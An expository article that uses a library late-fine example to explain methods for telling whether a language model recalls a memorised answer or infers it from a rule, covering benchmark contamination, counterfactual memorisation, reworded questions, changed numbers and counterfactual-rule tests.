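# How to tell whether a language model infers an answer from a rule or recalls a source that states it

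## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are often billions of numbers. Developers set these by running the model over a very large collection of text and adjusting them slightly at each step, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Later stages of training add worked examples and rewards for good answers. For the most part, a correct prediction counts the same in training whether the model has stored the sentence or learned a way to work out the answer.

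A correct answer is hard to interpret because a model can produce the same text by applying a rule or by recalling a source. Suppose a public library charges 20 cents a day for late books after three free days, and an FAQ entry on its website lists the charge for a book ten days late as $1.40. Someone asks a language model what the borrower of such a book owes, and it answers "$1.40". The model may have subtracted the free days and multiplied by the daily rate ((10 − 3) × $0.20 = $1.40), or it may have repeated the FAQ entry, which was in its training data.

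The difference matters when the question changes. A model that does the calculation will also be right about a book eleven days late ($1.60) and can adjust if the library raises its charge, while a model that has only the FAQ entry will be right only about ten days.

*Single-source recall* is producing an answer because one training document, or copies of it, states that answer. *Inference from a rule* is producing an answer by applying a general rule to the facts of the case, even if some document also states the result. Finding the FAQ page in the training data therefore does not show that the model recalled the answer, because it could have been trained on the page and still have calculated the answer from the rule.

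### Why held-out questions no longer settle it

The traditional way to rule out recall is to hold some questions out of the training data and test the model on those. This works if the training and test sets stay separate. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) observe in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the two sets can no longer be kept separate when models train on trillions of tokens of text.

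*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several causes: files scraped from the test's own repository, blog posts and teaching materials that walk through the solutions, practice sets for later training stages, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a better score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new tests soon become contaminated too, because people copy them into other repositories, forums and derived datasets.

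One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories, each paired with a fix written by a human programmer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. For some of the problems, all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the task. Because GPT-5 could see the fixes while it asked, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

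Developers filter their data, but the usual filters look for long runs of shared characters or words, so they miss pages that pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such pages semantic duplicates. They searched for them in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, covering all of the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the rest, about 260 gigabytes. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

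Their next experiment is more troubling for held-out tests, because training on disguised versions of some benchmark questions also raised accuracy on the others. They took half of the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, wrote four disguised versions of each, and mixed these into 10,000 ordinary training examples. They estimate that duplicates of a given question occur at roughly this rate in real training data. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR, which had no duplicates, ended up 10 to 11 points higher than in models trained only on ordinary examples. In a companion experiment, Olmo 3 did not improve on a similar set of detective puzzles, which suggests that it had learned something particular to MuSR, although it scored close to chance on those puzzles to begin with.

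### Several routes to $1.40

A model could recall an answer from a single source, such as one FAQ entry on a library's web page, though this becomes less likely as the amount of other training text grows. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text, but one also received extra passages, biographies and test questions, each inserted between 1 and 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the test sets. In models trained on 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies generally had less effect.

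Other answers appear in many separately written documents. Thousands of pages give the height of Mount Everest, and a model that states it depends on none of them in particular. Thirty websites that reproduce the library's FAQ, however, still count as one source. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that a family of models could reproduce word for word. Most were *recitation*, meaning text with at least six duplicates in the training data. Some were *reconstruction*, meaning text that follows a pattern the model can continue, such as a numbered list. The rest were *recollection*, meaning text that the models had seen only a few times, and its share rose from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Much of the recollected text was legal or religious and probably had close variants elsewhere in the data, so these figures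 overstate how often a model learned a passage from one document alone.

A model's output can match a training document word for word even if the model did not recall that document. For example, a model may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because the name is a common placeholder. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) re-examined passages that had been labelled as memorised under an earlier criterion. In the largest models they tested, 55% to 90% of these passages were ordinary enough that the models would also readily produce them after unrelated openings.

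*Procedural knowledge* is knowledge of how to carry out a kind of task, drawn from many documents that show the method. A model can learn from pages about parking, car hire and phone bills to subtract a free allowance and multiply the rest by a daily rate, even if none of those pages mentions a library. A model needs this kind of knowledge to infer the library fine.

A model can also reach a correct answer by guessing from associations. Asked where Astrid Lindgren was born, it may answer "Sweden" because it recalls her biography or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* They re-examined 1,209 correct answers that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts and judged that 510 of them probably rested on such cues. Similarly, a model that has learned only that library fines are small sums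 will sometimes guess $1.40.

These routes form a range, and Ruis and colleagues describe its two ends. At one end, a few specific documents contribute heavily to an answer and the rest hardly matter. At the other, a great many loosely related documents each contribute a little, and they contribute in much the same way to many different questions. A single answer can also draw on more than one route. OpenAI gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway. In its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, it noted that this parameter had perhaps arrived around version 4.1 or 4.2. It had recalled the name and may have worked out the surrounding code itself, but the transcript does not show how much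 of that code it also recalled.

The library question also has an important mixed case. A model might remember the rule (20 cents, three free days) from the library's website and then calculate the fine. This counts as inferring the fine, even though the model recalled the rule, because it didn't need a document that stated the $1.40.

### The ideal test

What would settle the matter is a second model that never saw the FAQ entry and is otherwise the same. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. For an item *x* in a training collection *D*, the *counterfactual memorisation* of *x* is

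mem(*x*) = E[ M(A(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∈ *S* ] − E[ M(A(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∉ *S* ]

Here *S* is a random part of *D*, A(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and M is that model's accuracy on *x*. E is the average over many random choices of *S* and over the randomness in training. The result is the expected accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x*, minus the expected accuracy on *x* of models trained without it.

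Suppose the item is the FAQ entry, and accuracy is how often a model completes its question with "$1.40". Researchers train eight small models, each on a random half of a collection of web pages, and four of the halves include the entry. Each model answers the question ten times. The four trained on the entry are right 9, 10, 8 and 9 times, an average of 0.90. The other four are right 3, 2, 4 and 3 times, an average of 0.30. So mem(*x*) = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and most of the first group's accuracy depends on having trained on the entry. If the second group had averaged 0.88, the score would have been 0.02, and the entry would have made almost no difference.

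A low score does not prove inference, though. If thirty other sites carry the same FAQ, models trained without one copy will still recall the entry from the others. Zhang and colleagues found that, among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). They count this as a merit because they wanted to set common knowledge aside and isolate rare text. It is a problem for telling recall from inference, and the remedy is to remove every copy.

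The FAQ entry might be the only place in the training text that mentions the three free days. A model trained without it would then get the fine wrong because it lacked the rule, even if it could do the arithmetic. A fair test of inference has to remove the stated answer but keep the rule, either elsewhere in the training text or in the question itself.

The main obstacle to comparing models trained with and without a document is cost. One pair of models is not enough, because two training runs differ by chance, and that variation hides the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of the three text collections they studied, each on a random quarter of the documents, and these were tiny models of about 112 million parameters. Tiwari and colleagues needed 50 extra training runs, again with a very small model, to score just 50 passages by removing each in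 turn. By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on computing in 2024 for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Repeating runs of that kind hundreds of times would be far too expensive a way to find out how a model reached its answer about a library fine.

The practical methods therefore substitute for this experiment. Some change the question and check how the answer changes. Others search the training data for the source, estimate the effect of removing it (mainly with influence functions), or examine the model's internal activity.

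### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have run limited versions of the ideal test, using small models or brief extra training, and these give some idea of how recall behaves when a question changes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers either reworded the problems or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to nearly zero, the same level as models that had never seen the test. These models could not do the mathematics, so their higher scores had come from recall alone.

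Recall can survive rewording. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) gave models extra training on arbitrary key-value pairs, then asked questions that depended on a pairing, with four values to choose from. Because the pairings were arbitrary, models could not find the right value by reasoning. Training on the pairing raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points over a chance level of 25%, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when the questions were reworded. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on several differently worded versions of a biography could supply its details in answer to new phrasings, but failed multiple-choice questions they had seen only in paraphrase.

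An answer that survives rewording is thus weak evidence of inference. Changes to the case or to the rule separate the two explanations more sharply, because there the stored answer is wrong. For a model that relies on one route alone, the predictions are these:

| What changes | Single-source recall | Inference from a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | Accuracy drops if the model stored the wording; it may hold if the model stored the content | Still $1.40 |
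| The case: twelve days late | $1.40 again, or a guess | (12 − 3) × $0.20 = $1.80 |
| The rule: 25 cents a day | $1.40 again, or a guess | (10 − 3) × $0.25 = $1.75 |
| The training data: no copy of the FAQ answer | Accuracy drops to the level of guessing | Little change, as long as the model still has the rule |

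## Rewording the question and posing new cases under the same rule

The simplest tests keep the rule fixed and edit the question. The answer should stay the same if the edit only rewords the question, and change if it alters the facts of the case.

In the library example, a tester first rewords the question about a book ten days late: "I brought a book back ten days after it was due. What do I have to pay?" The answer is still $1.40. The tester then asks about a book 13 days late, which costs (13 − 3) × $0.20 = $2.00. A model that infers its answers from the rule should answer $1.40 and then $2.00. If it answers $1.40 both times, it has probably stored the content of the FAQ entry and ignored the new number. If it gets the reworded question wrong, it may have stored only the entry's wording, or it may have misread the new version.

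One new case is rarely enough. If the rule charges 20 cents a day after three free days, a model that had learned a charge of 14 cents a day with no free days would still correctly answer $1.40 for ten days. Its error would show only at 13 days, where it would answer $1.82 instead of $2.00. A model might also guess $2.00 because it is a round number. It is safer to ask about several cases, such as 5 days ($0.40), 8 days ($1.00) and 24 days ($4.20), and to include one of two days, when the borrower owes nothing although the formula gives minus 20 cents.

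In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of edit to school mathematics. They were studying *latent reasoning*, which is reasoning that a model does without writing it out. They tested three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 word problems in 11 languages. The models solved some problems even when they had to answer without any written reasoning, which could be latent reasoning or recall. For each model and language, the researchers took the problems that the model had solved this way in at least one of ten attempts. They reworded each problem without changing the numbers, and separately changed one number so that the old answer became wrong.

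In English, the largest model, again answering at once, solved 81% of the reworded problems and returned the old answer to 32% of the problems with a changed number. When it could write out its reasoning, these figures were 99% and 20%. Results were worse in languages with less training text. In Swahili, the smallest model returned the old answer 52% of the time when it answered at once. About 10% of the number changes did not change the correct answer, so the figures overstate recall. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some problems but mostly recalculated the answers.

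The rewording results support that conclusion better than the results from changing the numbers do. The 32% measures only how often the model gave the old answer, so a model that guessed a different wrong number would score as well as one that recalculated. Accuracy on the new answer is more useful, and a tester should report both.

### What a reworded question rules out

Passing a paraphrase test rules out only verbatim recall, because a model can store a fact in a form that survives rewording, as Singh's models did. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports something similar for false statements that models produced during their own later training. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure how well the models had memorised these statements. The scores held up when the researchers shuffled the options and, for two of the models, when they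 wrote new wrong options.

The training data may also already contain paraphrases of a test question, like the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found. A reworded question may then be just one more version of a question the model has seen.

Researchers sometimes use an even weaker test, checking whether a model can recite the question. *Large Language Models Evaluation of Medical Licensing Examination* tested three models on 600 questions from China's 2023 medical licensing examination. In a spot-check of 20 questions, none of the models could complete the text word for word, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models were reasoning. But a failed attempt at extraction is no evidence against memorisation, because a model may hold a text in a form that a particular prompt does not bring out, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains.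 A better argument against memorisation in the examination study is that its questions came from an internal archive that was not on the open web.

A failed paraphrase test is ambiguous too, because the rewording may have made the question harder. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), rewording had little effect on average accuracy, but in one medical question it renamed the diagnostic tests and changed the terms in the answers, which made it hard to match the options to the question. A tester can have someone check each reworded version, and can also reword some questions that the model cannot have seen. If accuracy drops as much on those as on the others, the rewording caused the drop.

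### Removing the correct option

Multiple-choice questions in any subject allow a different edit. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. They reasoned that a model could no longer find the answer by its association with the question and would have to reject every other option. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) had already used this substitution, and credits Kadavath and colleagues with an earlier study in 2022.

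They ran the test on MMLU, a public set of questions in 57 subjects, and on a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set. The losses varied widely by model. On MMLU in English, DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from 72% to 60%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the larger loss on the public set as a sign of contamination. However, the models can hardly have memorised the unpublished private questions, and they still lost half their accuracy on them, so most of the loss must have another cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is also well below the 25% that random guessing would give on four options, so the model was avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is usually wrong. They also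 report larger losses in a question's original language than in translation, but their averages show slightly smaller losses in the original language (on MMLU, 57% in English and 58% in Spanish).

A more basic problem is that a model with a clear memory of the answer could pass the test. Suppose the library question offers $0.80, $2.00, $2.60 and "None of the other answers". A model that calculates $1.40 can choose the last option because $1.40 isn't listed, but so can a model that recalls $1.40 from the FAQ. The test does detect models that pick the most familiar-looking option.

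People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 on such questions. In the paper's own experiments with 28 models on MMLU, accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option, but changed little when it replaced a wrong one. The loss was smallest in mathematics (18% for college mathematics, against 66% for business ethics), probably because a model can calculate an answer before comparing it with the options. Replacing the correct option also makes some questions ambiguous. If a tester removes the correct answer "a fetus", for example, "an embryo" may seem close enough.

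Tam and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B extra training on examples in which "none of the above" was sometimes correct. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed (63.2% to 63.6%). The model had needed practice with the format, so its earlier low score was poor evidence that it had been recalling answers.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models lost accuracy, even though the prompt encouraged them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 lost least, falling from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B lost most, falling from 80.9% to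 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues attribute the losses to pattern matching, but they had no human comparison group, and with only 68 questions the estimates are rough. The original questions are now too easy to separate the best models. By April 2026 the top score on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard was 96.5%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models.

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) extended the method to questions about medical images. Every model again lost substantial accuracy, and the answers that changed tended to be those the model had been less certain about beforehand. This pattern fits shaky knowledge at least as well as recall, since a model would be expected to give a firmly memorised answer with high confidence.

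A model can also score too well by choosing "none of the above" whenever it is confused. *DialToM* (2026), which tests how well models predict the course of a conversation, controls for this. Mistral Nemo chose "none of the above" in 73% to 86% of cases where that option was correct, and in only 4% to 11% of matched cases where it was wrong, so confusion cannot explain most of the model's correct answers.

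### New numbers in old problems

Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem is equivalent to changing ten days to 13. This test clearly exposed recall in the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, which could not do the mathematics at all. Results from more capable models are harder to interpret because new numbers can make a problem more difficult.

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2 13B on GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems. Its accuracy fell from 82.0% on the original problems to 25.6% on altered versions. Some altered versions had longer numbers or decimals, and others used base 2, which changes the rule as well as the case. The researchers pooled the results, so the 25.6% does not show how much each change contributed.

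They also tested the bare equations from the same problems, without the stories. Accuracy on the equations fell from 89.8% to 39.3%, or about 50 points, compared with 56 points for the full problems. Most of the drop on the full problems therefore probably came from unfamiliar arithmetic, and little from losing a memorised story.

Li and colleagues call this memorisation, but they use the word for any tendency to produce tokens that often occur together in training text. In one of their examples, a model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that one kind was "appearing 5 times", apparently because "appearing 5" is a common phrase. That association comes from many documents, so it is not single-source recall. A test for single-source recall should use new numbers about as difficult as the old ones, such as 13 days late rather than 1,013.5.

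### Vignettes written after the training cut-off

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) studies cases in which a rule's text conflicts with its purpose. Earlier experiments had shown that people give weight to both, and that models' judgements closely match people's. But the short stories (vignettes) in those experiments were online before the models' *training cut-off*, the date after which no text entered their training data, so the models could have been repeating what they had read.

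The researchers therefore wrote a matching new version of each published vignette. There were four rules, which banned dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. Each rule had four cases. The restaurant's rule was there to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers:

| Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? | Published vignette | New vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
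| Yes | Yes | A man brings an unruly dog | A woman brings a noisy dog |
| Yes | No | A blind man brings a trained guide dog | A disabled man brings a well-behaved service dog |
| No | Yes | A man brings a naughty monkey | A woman brings a squawking parrot |
| No | No | Colleagues meet over dinner | Two friends have lunch |

The study compared 115 people with four models: Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Each person read all 16 vignettes from one of the two sets and rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the character had broken the rule. The researchers ran each model 240 times in the same way. The new vignettes went online only after May 2024, the latest training cut-off among the models.

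Both the text and the purpose of a rule affected every model's ratings, on new vignettes as well as published ones. Among people, breaking the text of a rule raised the rating by 3.08 points on the published vignettes and 2.78 on the new ones. Among the models, it raised the rating by 3.08 to 4.2 points on the published vignettes and 2.62 to 3.54 on the new ones. The effect of purpose on the models' ratings rose from a range of 1.7 to 2.56 points on the published vignettes to a range of 2.43 to 3.19 on the new ones.

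The drop in the effect of text surprised the researchers, who had carefully matched the two sets of stories and preregistered a prediction that they would give the same results. The new stories evidently differed from the old in some subtle way that led people and all four models to give the text less weight. The shift was small in people (about 0.3 points, *p* = 0.036) and clearer in the models.

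Nunes and colleagues count both findings as evidence against rote memorisation. The models could not have memorised answers to the new vignettes, which were not yet online, or copied the shift from published results, since nobody had measured it. A follow-up with four newer, smaller models also found close agreement with people (a median correlation of 0.91), even when the researchers changed the instructions or reversed the rating scale. But the new vignettes were online by then, so these models may have been trained on them.

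Another pair of experiments gave more mixed results. People who have to answer within four seconds lean towards a rule's purpose, while people who have to wait 15 seconds lean towards its text. The researchers gave models the same time instructions, which don't change how long a model computes before a one-token answer. A model that was repeating the published findings should still copy the human pattern. The instructions had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, while Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus copied part of the pattern. The newer Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, which the researchers acknowledge raises concerns about memorisation. These effects were much less stable than those of text and purpose when the instructions changed. The two models might also have been imitating a person in a hurry, which would not require remembering the study.

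The main experiment doesn't rule out that the model answers by analogy. A model that had stored the usual verdict on the naughty monkey could apply it to the similar case of the squawking parrot without using the rule. This would take more than matching words, because the model would have to recognize that the service dog is like the guide dog, not the unruly dog. But its answers would still depend on the published cases.

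The shared shift could also come from analogy. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models both rely on pattern matching for everyday reasoning. If so, a subtle change in the stories could shift both groups' answers in the same direction. A stronger test would include cases that don't closely resemble any published ones, such as a diner who plays a loud recording of barking.

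### Cases generated on demand

A computer program can produce many more new cases. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) built one for US bankruptcy law. Federal and state exemptions let people who file for bankruptcy protect some of their property from creditors, up to set limits. If the limit for a car is $4,450, the owner of a $6,000 car stands to lose $1,550 unless another exemption covers the rest. When several possessions qualify for the same exemptions, even lawyers can find it difficult to work out the best allocation.

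Legal experts encoded the federal rules and those of five states so that a computer can apply them, and labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that cover them. A program picks some possessions and a history of where the debtor has lived, then turns them into a story using templates that a legal professional has checked. It finds the correct answer by searching the lawful allocations. The prompt includes the relevant statutes, so a model does not have to recall the law. Because the program has just generated the case, a model is very unlikely to have seen the answer.

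The published test has 9,765 cases, and the researchers ran it on 13 models, the newest from 2025. They scored answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong items. On the basic cases, the best score on each of the five tasks was above 0.9, which is strong evidence that the top-scoring models could apply the statutes to new facts. On the advanced cases, no model scored above 0.63 on any task.

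Difficulty explains much of that gap. Which state's law applies depends on where the debtor lived in the 730 days before filing. Models built for reasoning had perfect or nearly perfect scores when the debtor had lived in one place, and their scores usually dropped by less than 0.03 when there were two. From three places to four, every one of these models' scores fell by at least 0.145. The models had no stored answers to recall, so a sharp fall on harder variants does not by itself show that a model's earlier successes were recall.

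The same caution applies to edits that should not change the answer. Servantez and colleagues added legally irrelevant details to some cases, such as a savings account that belonged to the debtor's nephew. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled such details well on four of the tasks. Their scores fell substantially on the hardest task, which was to set out the best complete allocation of exemptions.

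## Changing the rule and watching whether the answer follows

A tester can also keep the case the same and change the rule. The question about a book ten days late might now begin, "The library charges 20 cents a day after five free days." The fine is then (10 − 5) × $0.20 = $1.00. A model that follows the stated rule will answer $1.00, while one that repeats the FAQ entry will answer $1.40.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave this test a general form. They describe a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a set of conditions *w*, which they call a world. In the library example, *f* is working out a fine, *x* is the number of days late, and *w* includes the daily charge and the number of free days. The test keeps *f* and *x* and changes only *w*:

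*f*(10 days; three free days) = $1.40

*f*(10 days; five free days) = $1.00

The *default rule* is the version of a rule that is most common in ordinary text, such as counting in base 10. A *counterfactual variant* of a task replaces the default rule with a stated alternative but keeps the method of solution the same. If the original task and the variant are equally hard, a model with a general method should do about equally well on both, while a model whose method works only under the default rule should do worse on the variant.

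Addition in base 9 is the best-known example. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 27 and 62, we begin with the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 is nine. Nine is written 10, so we put down 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so the answer is 100. In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81, and 81 is 9 × 9, which is written 100 in base 9. A model that keeps adding in base 10 will answer 89, which can't be a base 9 number because it contains the digit 9.

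### Eleven tasks under changed conditions

Wu and colleagues built variants of 11 tasks: addition, running code, writing code, grammar, logic, locating objects in a room, drawing, playing chords, recalling melodies, chess and the card game SET. They tested four models that were current in 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. For addition, they used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer.

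A model might fail a variant because it has not understood the new rule, so the researchers added *comprehension checks*, easy questions that test whether it has. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. The number after 38, for example, is 40 in base 9 and 39 in base 10. For the library, a check could ask how much is owed on a book four days late, which is nothing with five free days and 20 cents with three.

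These are some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to reason step by step:

| Task | What changed | Default accuracy | Variant accuracy | Comprehension check on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Predicting what a program prints | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
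| Giving the coordinates of objects in a room | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises rewritten to defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

On the chess task, guessing would score 50%. The programming task used an invented language, ThonPy, which is Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Item 4 of "qrstu" is therefore "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's first attempt at the 53 problems where the numbering mattered worked 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy.

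A model that ignored the new rule could still score 50% on the base-9 check. Half of the check's numbers ended in 0, and the number after each of those is the same in base 9 and base 10 (31 follows 30 in both). Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, so their scores of less than 1% on the base-9 sums may mean only that they had not understood the rule. GPT-4's 90% is more informative, because even if all its errors were on numbers where the two bases give different answers, it got 80% of those right, about twice its accuracy on the sums.

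Models generally did better on variants that are common in ordinary text. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best on drop D, which many guitarists use. PaLM-2 located objects more accurately when north and south were swapped (95% against 84%), perhaps because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis.

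GPT-4 also improved a great deal in some bases when the prompt included worked examples. One example in base 8 raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. Sixteen examples in base 9 raised it from 38.6% to 88.4%, still short of its 99.9% in base 10. The scores without examples therefore understated what the model could do in those bases. In base 11, however, one example lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 25.7%.

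Wu and colleagues saw a further sign of memorisation when they tested longer numbers. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. They reasoned that extra digits should make little difference to memorised answers. But GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have stated the sums of most of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A better explanation is that GPT-4 had a well-practised method for adding in base 10 and could not fully carry it over to other bases. This is procedural knowledge tied to a default rule rather than single-source recall, although "reciting" in the paper's title could suggest such recall.

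### Tests on later models

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, ran newer models on Wu's arithmetic task and on a code task with altered programming conventions. They scored the answers with F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Changed number base | Changed programming convention |
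|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 71.5 |
| o4-mini-high | 80.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.4 | 41.2 |

These figures can't be compared with GPT-4's 38.6%, because Yang and colleagues used a different measure and gave the models a correct outline of which quantities in each problem depended on which others. They also didn't report scores under the default rules, so we can't tell how much of each model's shortfall came from the rule change. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these models.

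Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared default and altered rules using two small models they had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. They had found that ordinary held-out questions were no longer very informative. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% on a competition mathematics test whether they trained it on separate practice questions or on the test questions themselves.

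For the new test, Gemini 2.5 Pro took competition problems, replaced a real mathematical rule in each with an invented one, and wrote a new solution. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a set of ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

One altered problem reversed the usual order of operations, putting addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The model had to evaluate (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) at *x* = 0. Under the new rule, the top is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the bottom is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, got −2 on the top as well, and answered 1. Another problem changed the rule for counting the divisors of 12 to adding (2 + 1) and (1 + 1), which gives 5. The model multiplied them, as the real rule requires, and answered 6.

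Chen and colleagues call the order-of-operations example definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows. The scores do not support a claim that strong, because the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 41.2% of the altered problems, and the ordinary rules would usually have led it to a wrong answer. The comparison is also rough, because the altered problems came from only part of the ordinary set and the researchers report no comprehension check. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Ambiguous or unsolvable problems are therefore too few to explain a fall of more than 30 points, but the reviewers' criteria did not include whether Gemini's own answers were right.

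### RE-IMAGINE and its three levels of change

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, a project at Microsoft Research, sorted changes to a problem into three levels. They took the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things go together, intervening to change one of them, and imagining how things would have gone otherwise. Applied to a library question that states the rule, the levels look like this:

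| Level | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, observe | None: ten days late, three free days, 20 cents a day | $1.40 |
| 2, mutate | The book is 13 days late | $2.00 |
| 2, mutate | The question adds that the book has 300 pages | $1.40 |
| 3, imagine | "Suppose there were five free days instead of three" follows the original question | $1.00 |
| 3, imagine | "Suppose there were also a handling charge of 50 cents" follows the original question | $1.90 |

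At level 2, the researchers edit the problem before the model sees it. At level 3, they keep the original wording and add a sentence that revises it, so the model has to override something it has just read. Most of these revisions change a detail of one problem and rarely contradict a rule as widespread as counting in base 10.

To change a problem, a program translates it into short Python code, alters the code, has a language model describe the alteration in ordinary English, and runs the new code to get the correct answer. For school mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and then translated each altered problem back into code. The researchers kept a problem only if that code gave the expected answer. When they checked 50 examples of each type by hand, between 0% and 6.67% were invalid.

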